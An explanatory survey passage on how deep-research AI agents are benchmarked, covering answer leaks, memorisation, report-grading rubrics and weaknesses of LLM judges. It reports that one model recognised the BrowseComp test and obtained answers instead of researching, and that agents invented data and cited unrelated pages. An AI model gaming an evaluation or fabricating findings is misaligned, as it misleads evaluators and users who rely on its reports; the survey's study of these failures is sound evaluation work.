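A high score is less clear evidence that a model can find unfamiliar information. *LiveBrowseComp* reports that MiniMax M2.5, one of several models tested on BrowseComp questions without any tools, still got 44.5% right in at least one of four attempts. In a second experiment, six models could search a fixed library from which every document supporting the right answer had been removed. The average success rate over four attempts was 26.1% without search and only 6.2% with access to this library. In a related analysis, more than half of all search queries relied on information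 that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning. The paper concludes that agents often guess from memory and use the web to confirm the guess.

The first result is strong evidence that BrowseComp partly measures what a model already knows. The second is harder to interpret because a careful researcher should drop a hunch they can't support, but the scoring gives "I could not find this" no more credit than a confident wrong answer.

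To take memory out of the picture, the researchers wrote 335 new questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. No model got 2% of them right without searching. People found the new questions about as hard as BrowseComp's, solving 31%, but every model did worse:

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp |
|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% |
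| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 40.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% |

Nine of the eleven models fell by 27 to 36 points. DeepSeek v3.2, the weakest on BrowseComp, fell by only 14 and overtook several others. The models date from spring 2026 or earlier and all ran in the same plain scaffold, so a commercial product would probably score higher. They still outperformed the human annotators in most cases. All of them can find things they don't already know, but they do it much less often than their BrowseComp scores suggest.

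These tests hardly cover other parts of research. The agent never has to choose a question, because the test supplies one with a guaranteed answer. It seldom has to weigh sources that disagree, since the question writer has chosen facts that settle the answer. *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026) describes headline scores on browsing tests as largely saturated. Its tasks are designed to require more of the research process, including reconciling sources and deriving figures that no page states.

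BrowseComp also can't show whether an agent can recognize when the evidence is insufficient. If a blank and a wrong answer both score zero, a guess can only raise the score. Training or tuning an agent for such a test therefore doesn't reward it for reporting that it found no answer, yet a user of a research report would often much rather see a gap than an invented figure. Some of FutureSearch's tasks do test this, because no reliable source for the number exists and the agent should report that. So does *DeepWeb-Bench*, whose rubric specifies when an agent should report information as unavailable, according to *Web$hell* (2026), a paper on web agents that uses the benchmark.

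### How answers leak

Contamination can raise a model's score without making the model better at research. The model may have seen the questions or answers in its training data, or it may find them on the web during the test.

Leaks through training are hard to measure. A model that answers a BrowseComp question without tools may have seen the question with its answer during training, or it may know enough about the subject, such as television, to answer it. Tests without tools count both cases together. The distinction hardly matters for measuring how well the model searches, since neither case required a search.

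Leaks during the test leave traces that an evaluator can look for. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, examined the logs of Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent from Alibaba, on six sets of medical questions. They distinguished three things an agent might run into:

- links to pages that host the test or similar exam material
- a page with the question or its source text but no answer
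- a page with both the question and the answer

Only the last clearly helped. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent came across the answer to nearly a quarter of the questions. Its current answer was right 19% of the time just before it opened such a page and 79% just after. (The first figure is a little unfair to the agent, because Wang and colleagues counted it as wrong whenever it had not yet proposed an answer.)

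Commercial systems run into leaks too. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on US medical licensing exams. These leaks had little room to raise its score, because Gemini got 97% of these questions right with search turned off and 99% with it on.

Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflated scores by up to 4 percentage points, but the evidence for this figure is weak. It comes from 149 biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a hard academic test. The agent scored 24.8% on all of them and 20.8% on those where its searches found no suspicious links. Yet it found an actual answer for only three of the 149 questions, which could add at most two points. The rest of the gap may come from other differences between the questions with and without suspicious links. On MedQA and MedMCQA,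 the agent did better on questions without suspicious links, so the same comparison would give the opposite result.

Blocking the leaked pages and running the same questions again is more informative. Anthropic did this on BrowseComp and reported the results in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which documents the model's tests. An improved detector flagged 11 answers that a team of agents had reached in unintended ways. With the leaked pages blocked, the agents still got 8 of the 11 right, and the overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. This drop reflects only the leaks that the new detector added to Anthropic's existing blocklist, so leaks could have a larger total effect on a run with no blocklist.

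Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) also reports cases where the model recognised the test and obtained its answers instead of doing the research.

The evidence so far suggests that leaked pages inflate leading models' BrowseComp scores less than the models' existing knowledge does. Blocking more pages lowered Opus 4.6's score by a quarter of a point, while most models scored around thirty points lower on questions about recent facts.

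### Remedies and what they cost

Blocking known pages is the easiest remedy, but it depends on finding the leaks. On one set of questions, Wang and colleagues' automatic detector caught 83% of the leaks that people had identified. Limiting the agent to trusted sources doesn't solve the problem either. Valyu, a research system that seems to search curated collections, found no leaked answers on MedQA, but its leak rate was 78% on a test whose questions come from abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical papers.

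Test designers can also keep questions or answers private. Mialon and colleagues withheld the answers to 300 GAIA questions, and FutureSearch published only a sample of eight tasks from the first version of its benchmark. Outsiders then can't check whether the answers are right or the questions are fair, so they have to trust the test's owner, which may have interests of its own. FutureSearch, for example, also uses its benchmark to improve the research tools it builds.

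Stored copies of the web make runs repeatable and let the evaluator remove pages that give answers away. Building them takes a lot of work. A typical collection ranges from about 10,000 pages for checking a claim to 110,000 for gathering evidence. If the collection lacks a page with key information, every agent may fail the task. If it lacks the misleading pages found on the live web, the task becomes too easy. Bosse and colleagues consider this second problem especially hard to avoid, because it is easier to predict the path to the right answer than the many paths to wrong ones. They also could not connect commercial research products to RetroSearch, so the systems most people use had to run on the live web. Stored copies also go out of date, because newer models learn in training about events that happened after the pages were saved.

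Using new questions is the most direct way to keep models from answering from memory, but it takes a lot of human labour. LiveBrowseComp had three people try each question and discarded any that someone solved within 30 minutes. Reviewers then checked the evidence, looked for other possible answers, and confirmed that nobody could have answered from older pages. Java and colleagues' inversion method takes less labour because they can apply it to newly published papers. But each new set of questions may be harder or easier than the last, so comparing scores across editions requires a measure of difficulty, such as LiveBrowseComp's human solve rates.

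Questions based on recent facts also don't stay new to models for long. LiveBrowseComp appeared in May 2026, and anyone can download it. FutureSearch lists April 2026 as the end of GPT-6 Astra's training data and May 2026 as the end of Claude Opus 5's. Some facts that were new to every model in the spring may therefore be in the training data of models released a few months later.

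## Tests that grade whole research reports

People mostly use deep research systems to write reports, and a report has no single correct version to grade it against. Two good analysts surveying the same market will choose different facts, arrange them differently and perhaps reach different conclusions. Evaluators therefore compare a report with another on the same question, or check it against a rubric. An LLM usually does the grading, so the accuracy of the scores depends on how accurately it grades.

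### Comparison with a reference report

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) began with 96,147 queries that people had put to a chatbot with web search. A language model picked out the 44,019 that called for several rounds of searching and a report, then sorted them into 22 topics. The benchmark's 100 tasks were divided among the topics in the same proportions, so the mix of topics reflects what people ask for. People with doctorates or more than five years' experience in the field wrote new tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, and deliberately made them harder than typical requests.

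The scoring works as follows:

1. An LLM judge reads the task and decides how much weight to give to comprehensiveness, depth, following instructions and readability. It does this several times, and the software averages the weights.
2. The judge writes specific criteria for each of these qualities, with a weight for each criterion.
3. The judge reads the system's report alongside a reference report on the same task and marks both on every criterion.
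4. The software adds up the weighted marks and calculates

score = 100 × report's marks / (report's marks + reference's marks).

A score of 50 means the report is as good as the reference. If the judge gives the report 8.1 and the reference 7.4, the score is 52.3. Du and colleagues added the reference because the judge tended to give every report high marks when it graded them one at a time.

The reference reports came from Google's Gemini Deep Research in April 2025. In *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worry that the evaluation is circular because one model's output sets the standard for others. The formula compares a system's marks with those of the reference reports, so a score above 50 doesn't show that a report would satisfy an expert. Gemini Deep Research scores 49.98 on the current leaderboard, as expected when a system is compared with its own work.

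In the original tests, Gemini scored 48.9, OpenAI's Deep Research 47.0, Perplexity's 42.3 and Grok's 40.2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with ordinary web search scored 40.7, slightly above Grok's research product.

A separate measure covers citations. A model extracts each claim that has a source, removes duplicates, fetches the cited page and decides whether it supports the claim. Citation accuracy is the share of these claims that are supported, and "effective citations" is the average number of supported claims per report.

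| System | Citation accuracy | Effective citations per report |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 81% | 111 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78% | 41 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90% | 31 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 84% | 8 |

Gemini leads in effective citations, but that count and its accuracy together imply roughly 25 unsupported claims in its average report, compared with three or four in Perplexity's. A system can also raise its count of effective citations just by writing more. Even a supported claim may be false if the source is wrong, which is one reason to audit citations separately.

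*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) criticizes DeepResearch Bench more broadly, arguing that a score for the final report is weak evidence of how well the agent searched and reasoned. The paper's version of the test adds refined prompts and checklists.

### Criteria written by people

Sharma and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, built a benchmark that pairs 101 requests with 2,593 criteria. It has no reference reports. People wrote all the criteria, between 20 and 43 for each request. One person drafted a request and its criteria, a second returned them for revision until satisfied, and a third made final changes. The writers had strong technical backgrounds and chose subjects they knew, but were not specialists in each subject. The project took more than 2,800 hours.

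Each criterion has a weight, and some weights are negative. For a request about whether social media has done society more good than harm, a report gains 5 points for covering at least five areas of society and 3 for discussing regulation. It loses 4 for making sweeping claims about mental health without citations.

The same judgments about a report can produce very different scores, depending on whether the judge can give half marks. In the paper's worked example, a report covers the five areas, omits regulation and makes some uncited claims. If the judge may only answer yes or no, the report loses no points for the uncited claims and gets 5 of 8 possible points, or 63%. If the judge can give half marks, it loses 2 points for them and gets 3, or 38%.

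At launch, the best products, from Google and OpenAI, scored under 68%. Sharma and colleagues attribute this mainly to the systems missing requirements the user had left implicit and reasoning poorly about what they had found.

Newer products also do worse on implicit requirements than on explicit ones. In *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), the Chinese company Meituan compares its own research system, LongCat, with three others. ChatGPT's research mode, running GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 84% on explicit requirements and 70% on implicit ones. Claude's scored 80% and 71%, and Gemini's 76% and 60%. Users will probably get a more complete report if they spell out what it must contain.

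### Current questions and real requests

LiveResearchBench, which a team led by Jiayu Wang presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, uses questions that need current information. Unlike some BrowseComp questions, these can't be answered from memory alone, but the evidence for them changes from month to month.

On the test's measure of coverage, Grok-4's research mode scored 86.3, OpenAI's o3-based Deep Research 85.0 and Perplexity's 65.5. GPT-5 with ordinary search scored 83.4, so the dedicated research modes had little or no advantage over a strong general model. Sharma and colleagues note that models drafted the grading criteria and people only reviewed them. Reviewers who start from a draft may overlook what it leaves out.

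*DRACO* (2026), from Perplexity, uses requests that people made to Perplexity Deep Research. An automated process rewrites the requests to protect users' privacy and make them harder, before human reviewers do a final check. Perplexity can repeat the process to produce new tasks as people's needs change.

Real requests are good evidence of what people want from these systems. But DRACO's tasks were selected and rewritten to challenge current agents, so a score on it doesn't measure how often an ordinary user gets a good report. The requests also come only from people who chose Perplexity, which sells one of the products that such a test compares.

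### Source files with traps in them

All of these tests give the agent a request and leave it to find its own material. In office work, the client often supplies the material, and it often contains mistakes. Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026) built 70 management consulting tasks around this problem in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*. Each task comes with two to four files, such as spreadsheets and reports, that contain what they call cognitive traps.

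Some traps imitate human error, such as a footnote that contradicts the main text or two tables in different units. Others catch agents that take shortcuts in calculation. In one task, an agent compares a telecoms company's contact centre with the best in the industry. The company's calls average 6.8 minutes, and a slide lists 5.5 minutes for the best centres. According to a footnote in another file, the 5.5 excludes training and complex calls, and the true figure is 6.2. The gap is therefore 0.6 minutes, but an agent that uses the slide's figure reports 1.3.

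In another task, a car parts maker asks whether it can win 10% of the European market within five years. A note in a spreadsheet restricts the company to exporting from India. An agent that misses the note may suggest building a factory or forming a joint venture, and so wrongly answer yes.

Graders first put each response through about 15 yes-or-no checks. A former consultant then rated it from 0 to 3 on five criteria, such as the accuracy of its data and the quality of its reasoning, and a second consultant reviewed the ratings. To be acceptable, a response had to pass at least 80% of the checks and average at least 2.5 across the five criteria, with no zeros.

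| | o3 Deep Research | Claude Opus 4.6 with search | Gemini 3.1 Pro Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable responses | 15.7% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| Average share of checks passed | 60.2% | 48.6% | 58.2% |
| Tasks with a missed trap | 10 | 24 | 13 |
| Tasks with invented data | 17 | 48 | 16 |
| Tasks with errors carried through calculations | 37 | 38 | 21 |
| Tasks where the agent read no files | 3 | 27 | 4 |
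| Tasks with a technical failure | 7 | 4 | 11 |

All three agents failed to produce an acceptable response to 45 of the 70 tasks, and no task got an acceptable response from all three. The acceptance rates correspond to eleven tasks for o3 and nine for each of the others, a difference too small to rank the agents.

The models differ more in the lower rows. Claude missed the most traps and invented data on more than two thirds of the tasks. In one response about delivery riders in India, it cited an electronics datasheet and two programming questions from Stack Overflow, all real pages but unrelated to the subject. o3 usually read its files but often carried an early arithmetic error through to the end. Gemini passed every check on 14.3% of tasks, more often than the others, but it also had the most technical failures.

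The results don't show that Claude is the easiest of the three to fool, because it apparently read no files on 27 tasks, and an agent can't spot a contradiction in a file it hasn't read. The scaffold may be at fault, and the number may not be stable. o3's count of such tasks fell from 20 in an earlier version of the results to 3, which Asthana and colleagues attribute to variation between runs. The counts in the lower rows come from a language model that sorted the graders' comments, so they leave out any missed trap that no grader mentioned.

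It is also unclear how much the traps contribute to the low acceptance rates, because measuring this would require running the same tasks with clean files. Some tasks are easier in one respect than they look. For example, the contact centre prompt specifies the report's last line, which names the recommended action, so the agent has to get the figures right but doesn't have to work out the main recommendation.

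### A map of what a report could cover

A report can be accurate and still leave out half the subject. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measures such omissions directly, using criteria taken from the links between Wikipedia articles. Researchers at Zhejiang University and Tencent released the benchmark in October 2026.

1. The researchers choose two starting articles in each of 24 subject areas. One is "Roguelike", a genre of video game.
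2. Software follows the links outward for up to three steps, and Claude Opus 4.8 chooses which ones to keep: 50 from the starting article and at most five from each later one. The result is a tree of about 1,500 relations between subjects. One chain runs from roguelikes to the game *Rogue*, then to permadeath (a character who dies stays dead), then to "save scumming" (restoring a saved game to escape death).
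3. Claude picks three groups of ten branches from each tree, where a branch is one link from the starting article plus everything beyond it. Each group becomes a case, which gives 48 × 3 = 144 cases.
4. For each case, Claude writes a research request about the group's broad themes and one criterion for every relation in it. The agent sees only the request.

The benchmark has 44,102 criteria, or about 306 per case. An LLM judge decides whether the report covers each relation, and partial coverage counts as no coverage.

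A simple percentage would treat a report that touches on every branch much like one that explores a few thoroughly. Huang and colleagues therefore calculate breadth and depth separately, from the outermost relations inward. Let x be 1 if the report covers a relation and 0 if it doesn't. For an outermost relation, breadth B and depth D both equal x. For any other relation,

B = 0.6x + 0.4 × (average B of the relations one step further out)

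D = 0.25x + 0.75d × (0.75 + 0.25x).

Here d is a weighted average of the depth scores one step further out, in which each score counts twice as much as the next best. The last bracket reduces credit for distant material when the report misses the link that leads to it.

Suppose two outermost relations lie beyond a given relation, and the report covers one of them. If the report also covers the given relation, B is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 and D is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.67 = 0.75. If the report misses the given relation, B falls to 0.2 and D to about 0.38.

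The breadth score for a case is the plain average over its ten branches, while the depth score again gives more weight to the best branches. Overall coverage is the geometric mean of the two, √(breadth × depth), which falls below their ordinary average when the scores are uneven. On a case about the British television producer Lew Grade, for example, Grok 4.5 scored 54.48 for breadth and 29.82 for depth, giving a geometric mean of 40.31 compared with an ordinary average of 42.15.

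Huang and colleagues tested 16 agents. Nine searched the live web, and the other seven searched a saved copy of Wikipedia.

| Agent | Breadth | Depth | Overall coverage | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.09 | 61.91 | 57.04 | 5,273 |
| Grok 4.5 | 49.06 | 53.69 | 50.98 | 1,732 |
| o3 Deep Research | 45.77 | 54.32 | 49.45 | 5,298 |
| Qwen3.8 Max, saved Wikipedia | 46.62 | 50.37 | 47.94 | 2,302 |
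| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.13 | 53.96 | 47.80 | 4,447 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 40.00 | 54.08 | 46.06 | 8,987 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 42.65 | 49.44 | 45.50 | 1,523 |
| Qwen3.8 Max, web search | 31.08 | 44.09 | 36.53 | 3,091 |
| Gemma 4 31B, saved Wikipedia | 30.43 | 34.82 | 32.00 | 630 |

The geometric mean of Claude Opus 5's average breadth and average depth is √(53.09 × 61.91) = 57.33, slightly more than the published 57.04. The two figures differ because Huang and colleagues take the geometric mean for each of the 144 cases and then average the results.

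The order matters because averaging breadth and depth across cases first hides the imbalance within each case. If an agent scores 80 for breadth and 40 for depth on one case, and 40 and 80 on another, its overall coverage is 56.6 on both, and so is the average. But its average breadth and average depth are both 60, so the geometric mean of those averages is 60. Averaging first never gives the lower figure, and the two methods agree only if the ratio of breadth to depth is the same in every case. For Claude they differ by just 0.29 points, which suggests that this ratio didn't vary much.

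Length doesn't explain the ranking. Grok came second with reports a fifth as long as Perplexity's. When Huang and colleagues asked the seven Wikipedia agents for reports of about 1,200 words on 24 cases, Qwen3.8 Max's score fell from 49.1 to 43.3, but the same three models stayed at the top.

The scaffold greatly affects scores. On a different sample of 24 cases, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 45.4 in the simple Wikipedia setup and 57.1 in Open Deep Research, a free scaffold from the company LangChain. Claude Opus 5 scored 58.7 on the same cases. In the LangChain scaffold, DeepSeek V4 Flash made about 134 searches per case instead of 10 and wrote reports five times as long.

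Qwen3.8 Max scored 11 points higher with the saved Wikipedia than with web search. Huang and colleagues interpret this as a difference in how the agent explores a subject in each setup. Part of the gap may have a simpler explanation. The grading criteria come from Wikipedia, so an agent limited to Wikipedia is searching the same source the criteria were drawn from.

### Is low coverage a failure?

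The best agent, at 57%, left out nearly half of the answer only if the request called for the missing material.

The roguelike request is about how the genre began in the late 1970s and early 1980s, which earlier games inspired it, how hardware limited it, how tabletop games influenced it, who the key people were, and why certain features lasted. One hidden criterion is that the report mentions that players get around permadeath by save scumming, which counts as cheating. Another is that it mentions that games can generate very large worlds from a starting number called a seed. A good historian could answer the request without mentioning either. o3 Deep Research mentioned the first and lost credit for omitting the second.

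Some requests even discourage the kind of coverage that the criteria reward. One, on the temperance movement, is for an explanation "without simply listing every organization or figure involved", yet a case has about 306 relations. Claude Opus 5's reports have about 17 words per criterion and Grok's fewer than six, so a report that covered everything would have to be very long or read like a list.

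Huang and colleagues checked whether the requests reveal the marking scheme. Of 7,385 hidden subjects in a sample, only eight were named in the request. This stops agents from copying the marking scheme, but it also means that most of the subjects a report is marked on are ones the user didn't ask for by name.

There are also good reasons to take the scores seriously. People commission research partly because they don't know what to ask, and a report on the origins of roguelikes that left out *Rogue* would plainly fail. The breadth formula gives most weight to close links like this one. In a full branch, the link from the starting article carries 60% of the weight, the next step 24% and the outermost step 16%, although the outermost step contains four fifths of the criteria.

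Expert ratings also support the measure. Three experts rated 72 reports for overall quality, and their ranking of the reports on each case had an average correlation of 0.83 with the overall coverage scores. The correlation was only 0.60 for a plain count of the criteria met. So reports with higher coverage tend to be better, at least among reports on the same request.

The percentage itself is much less meaningful, because it depends on which model builds the cases. Huang and colleagues rebuilt ten cases with Kimi K2.6 instead of Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Opus 5's coverage fell from 56.8% to 40.2%, and that of the other three agents tested fell by 12 to 18 points, because the new trees and requests were harder to match. Claude Opus 5 still came first, but its lead over Grok shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6, which may mean that the original version favoured a model from the same family as its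 builder.

Low coverage can also come from the writing stage. In a further test of the seven Wikipedia agents, the reports did not fully cover 47% of the relations that the retrieved material had fully covered. Some of those omissions were surely mistakes and others were sensible editing, but the score does not distinguish between them.

Low coverage is a failure when the report misses something central to the request, but the overall percentage doesn't show how often that happens. A reader would have to check which criteria the report missed, starting with those closest to the subject.

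### Current scores

*DeepResearch Bench II* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026), the successor to DeepResearch Bench, has 132 tasks with 9,430 criteria drawn from the contents of investigative articles by experts. The criteria cover information, analysis and presentation, and the score is the average share of criteria that a report meets. Agents may not use the article a task is based on, and a report loses a point whenever it cites that article for a claim that would meet a criterion.

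Meituan's technical report reproduces the official leaderboards of both tests as they stood on 14 September 2026. On the original test, a system called ATH-Voicepica-DeepResearch led with 55.99, followed by cellcog-max with 55.78. On the successor, OpenAI's o3-based Deep Research led with 43.00, followed by Gemini 3 Pro Deep Research with 41.40. The official list for the successor doesn't include the newer versions of these products, but Meituan ran its own tests of them:

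| System | DeepResearch Bench | DeepResearch Bench II | ResearchRubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat | 55.25 | 51.35 | 79.83 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 54.95 | 47.16 | 74.21 |
| Claude (Opus 5) | 53.43 | 48.18 | 72.91 |
| Gemini (3.7 Flash) | 50.21 | 46.72 | 64.92 |

LongCat's first place deserves some caution because Meituan used parts of two of these tests while developing the system, and the products were scored on different numbers of tasks. Its lead of 0.30 points over ChatGPT on the original test is too small to show that it is better.

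The breakdown of the successor's scores is more useful than the ranking. All four systems met 81% to 87% of the criteria for presentation but only 42% to 46% of those for information. Judged against what an expert chose to include, the reports are much less complete than they look. As with DRBench Pro, however, the request may not have required some of the missing facts.

The leading systems may already be close to the highest score that DeepResearch Bench's formula allows. A score of 56 means that a system earned roughly 27% more marks than the reference report, which is possible only if the reference earned at most about 79% of the available marks.

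### Why the numbers don't compare

OpenAI's o3-based Deep Research has taken most of these tests, and its results range from 15.7% to 85:

| Test | Result | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| LiveResearchBench | 85.0 | Marks for coverage and comprehensiveness |
| DRBench Pro | 49.45 | Weighted coverage of hidden relations |
| DeepResearch Bench | 47.84 | Marks relative to a 2025 reference report |
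| DeepResearch Bench II | 43.00 | Share of criteria from an expert's article |
| Consulting tasks with traps | 15.7% | Share of responses above a fixed standard |

These scores measure different things, so they don't show that the system is twice as good at current questions as at encyclopedic ones. A score of 47.84 on DeepResearch Bench means the system earned about 92% as many marks as the reference. A 43 on the successor means it missed more than half of the criteria. The 15.7% is based on a pass mark, so a response that falls just short counts the same as a useless one.

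Rankings are somewhat more consistent across tests than scores, but they sometimes change. OpenAI's product beats Perplexity's on most of the tests that Huang and colleagues reviewed, but Perplexity's leads on the coverage measure of another benchmark, Super Research. In Meituan's results, ChatGPT ranks above Claude on DeepResearch Bench but below it on that benchmark's successor.

A test can also change over time. DeepResearch Bench used Gemini 2.5 Pro as its judge at launch and now uses GPT-5.5. The four original products score about one point higher under the new judge, which is more than the gap between some neighbouring systems on the leaderboard. Mercor, a company that sells expert data, runs a separate *DeepResearch Bench II* leaderboard with 130 tasks and 9,287 criteria, slightly fewer than the official version. Its top score is 56.1%, thirteen points above the official leader's,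 but the two leaderboards have different tasks and list different systems, so the gap doesn't measure how much the technology has improved.

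## How far automatic graders can be trusted

Language models graded nearly all the reports in the previous section. The main exception was the consulting test, where former consultants rated the responses. All the open-ended benchmarks that *DRACO* lists for comparison use LLM judges. If these judges tend to miss a certain kind of mistake, reports that contain it will score too high on all these tests.

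### Agreement with human raters

Benchmark designers usually check a judge by comparing its ratings with people's. Du and colleagues did this in 2026 with 200 reports that people had already rated. The human raters agreed with one another 68.78% of the time, and each of the three models tested as judges agreed with the human ratings more often, by 1.3 to 3 percentage points. *DR-Arena*, an automated contest between research agents, reports a rank correlation of 0.94 between its ranking of six systems and one based on human preferences. With only six systems, that means the rankings are identical except for two adjacent systems that are swapped.

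Results like these show that judges can tell better systems from worse ones, but they don't show which mistakes the judges miss. A judge that never detects false citations will still agree with people whenever two reports differ in something more visible, such as how much they cover. It will also agree with people who didn't check the citations.

### Planting a known error

*Time to REFLECT*, from May 2026, tests judges on errors whose location is known. The researchers took trajectories and reports from research agents and had a language model insert one error into each, leaving everything else unchanged. Two annotators then confirmed that the original didn't contain this error and that the edit had introduced no other major error. Any other flaws in the original were in both versions.

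This produced 472 pairs: 140 with an error in the agent's reasoning, 132 with an error in its use of tools, and 200 with an error in the final report. Some of the inserted errors were:

- a report on enriching crops with selenium that names selenite instead of selenate, a different compound
- two citation numbers swapped, so that each claim points to the other's source
- an invented finding that over 60% of taxpayers miscalculate their marginal tax rate
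- a search that goes back to an experiment the agent had already covered

In the main test, the judge marks each version separately on general criteria such as coherence, and the software averages the marks. The judge succeeds on a pair only if the original's average is higher. The table shows how often six of the 14 judges succeeded.

| Judge | Reasoning | Tool use | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
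| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% | 27.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 50.8% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 1.5% | 39.5% |

The highest figure in each column is also the highest for all 14 judges, so none reached 55% on any part of the test.

Judges did especially poorly at checking evidence. In 54 of the tool-use pairs, the error was a claim attributed to the wrong source or a fact that appeared in no source. Claude Opus 4.7 did best on these pairs, getting 51.9% right. GPT-5.4 got 37.0% right, although it was correct on ten of the eleven pairs in which the agent had chosen the wrong tool.

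### What a tie means

Under this scoring rule, a judge that picked a winner at random would succeed half the time. Most results are below 50%, which suggests that ties were common. Qwen3-32B failed on all 140 reasoning pairs, almost certainly because it gave both versions the same score nearly every time.

A tie can mean that the judge missed the error, or that it detected the error but rated it too minor to deduct a mark. The published prompts for marking trajectories on separate criteria use a scale of 1 to 5, so the smallest possible deduction is a whole mark on one criterion. One planted error changes "admits" to "admit" in a report on differential equations, and a careful human grader might also give both versions the same marks.

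The rule can also overstate a judge's ability. A judge that detected no errors, but whose scores varied slightly between readings, might give both versions the same score in 20% of pairs and favor the right version by chance in another 40%. The accuracies therefore don't measure the share of errors that a judge detects, but they do show that its overall score often fails to drop when a report gets worse.

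### Pointing the judge to the error

The researchers also had some judges grade only the edited step and the steps before it, or only the edited part of a report. This raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 37.1% to 55.7% on reasoning and from 38.0% to 55.3% on reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose from 24.1% to 55.4% on reasoning and from 32.5% to 56.9% on reports.

An error makes up much more of a single passage than of a whole report, so it should be more likely to lower the score. The improvement suggests that many of the original failures occurred because the error was a small part of a long text. But these judges still failed on more than four in ten pairs, so length can't be the whole explanation. The test also picks out the passage with the error for the judge. In practice a judge would have to grade every passage, and these results don't show how often it would find fault with correct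 ones.

Grading a report in small parts also makes some faults harder to detect. For example, judges were better at identifying when a report had gone off topic if they read the whole report.

Another option is to show the judge both versions and ask which is better, so it doesn't have to express a small difference in whole marks. *Time to REFLECT* reports that the highest accuracies came from setups that were expensive to run, where the judge compared the versions directly and reasoned before answering, but it doesn't tabulate the gain. Comparing these versions is also easier than comparing real reports, because they differ only where the error is.

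Automatic judges were less accurate when they had to pick the original from a group that also contained four to seven flawed versions, and their accuracy fell most for trajectories. Part of the drop occurs because the original has to beat every alternative, and even one tie counts as a failure. Still, automatic judges cannot yet dependably find the one good report among eight.

### Long documents and expert opinion

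*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests judges by comparing them with experts instead of by planting errors. Its 1,944 cases include research reports, scientific surveys, medical reviews and creative writing. The documents average about 9,250 tokens (words or parts of words), whereas most earlier tests of judges used texts of a few hundred tokens.

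In most tasks, a judge was correct if it ranked two documents in the same order as the experts. The 32 combinations of model and method averaged 56.4% accuracy. The best, Qwen3-Max with reference material to compare against, reached 67.4%.

These results are somewhat better than random guessing, which could score below 50% because the judge had to rate two documents equally whenever the experts had. The experts' own ratings are also noisy. On the 200 human-rated reports from DeepResearch Bench, judges with a rubric agreed with the human raters 70.8% of the time on average, about as often as the raters agreed with one another.

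Judges did worse on 640 new reports that kept their original layout, including tables and figures, averaging 44.6% accuracy. A rubric raised their accuracy only from 41.8% to 47.9%.

One of the mistakes shows how a long report can mislead a judge. A user wanted to simulate an external electric field in Gaussian, a chemistry program, without knowing which way the molecule would face. The report ran to about 12,000 tokens on general methods and spent only a few sentences on the unknown orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

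The order of the documents also affects judges' choices. Chen and colleagues showed judges pairs of medical reviews in both orders. In 55.6% of pairs, GPT-5.2 chose the same position both times, and so a different review each time. Kimi K2.6 did this in 23.3% of pairs.

### Why the same judges do well on single criteria

Benchmark designers often report much better results. For DRBench Pro, Huang and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts on 3,695 criteria with labels that people had reviewed. Gemini's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for criteria that a report covers and criteria that it doesn't, was 0.893. It fell to 0.806 when partial coverage counted as a separate verdict.

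Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 models on 1,615 such decisions about research reports. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria that a report meets and on those it fails. Four of the judges also took the REFLECT test:

| Judge | Single criteria, balanced accuracy | Planted errors, whole report | Planted errors, edited part only |
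|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 32.5% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 35.0% | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 38.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9% | 46.5% | not tested |

People scored an average of 94.5% on the single criteria, so the best judge matched them.

Both sets of results can be true because the tasks are different. A criterion such as "mentions that players get around permadeath by save scumming" tells the judge exactly what to look for. In REFLECT, the judge has to detect errors without being told what they are. Catching the selenite error, for example, would require knowledge of the chemistry or a check of the source. Peng and colleagues also removed about 6% of the criteria they drew on because these were ambiguous or impossible to verify.

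High accuracy on single criteria shows that a judge applies a rubric correctly, but not that the rubric covers every serious mistake. A report can meet every criterion in the rubric and still contain an invented statistic.

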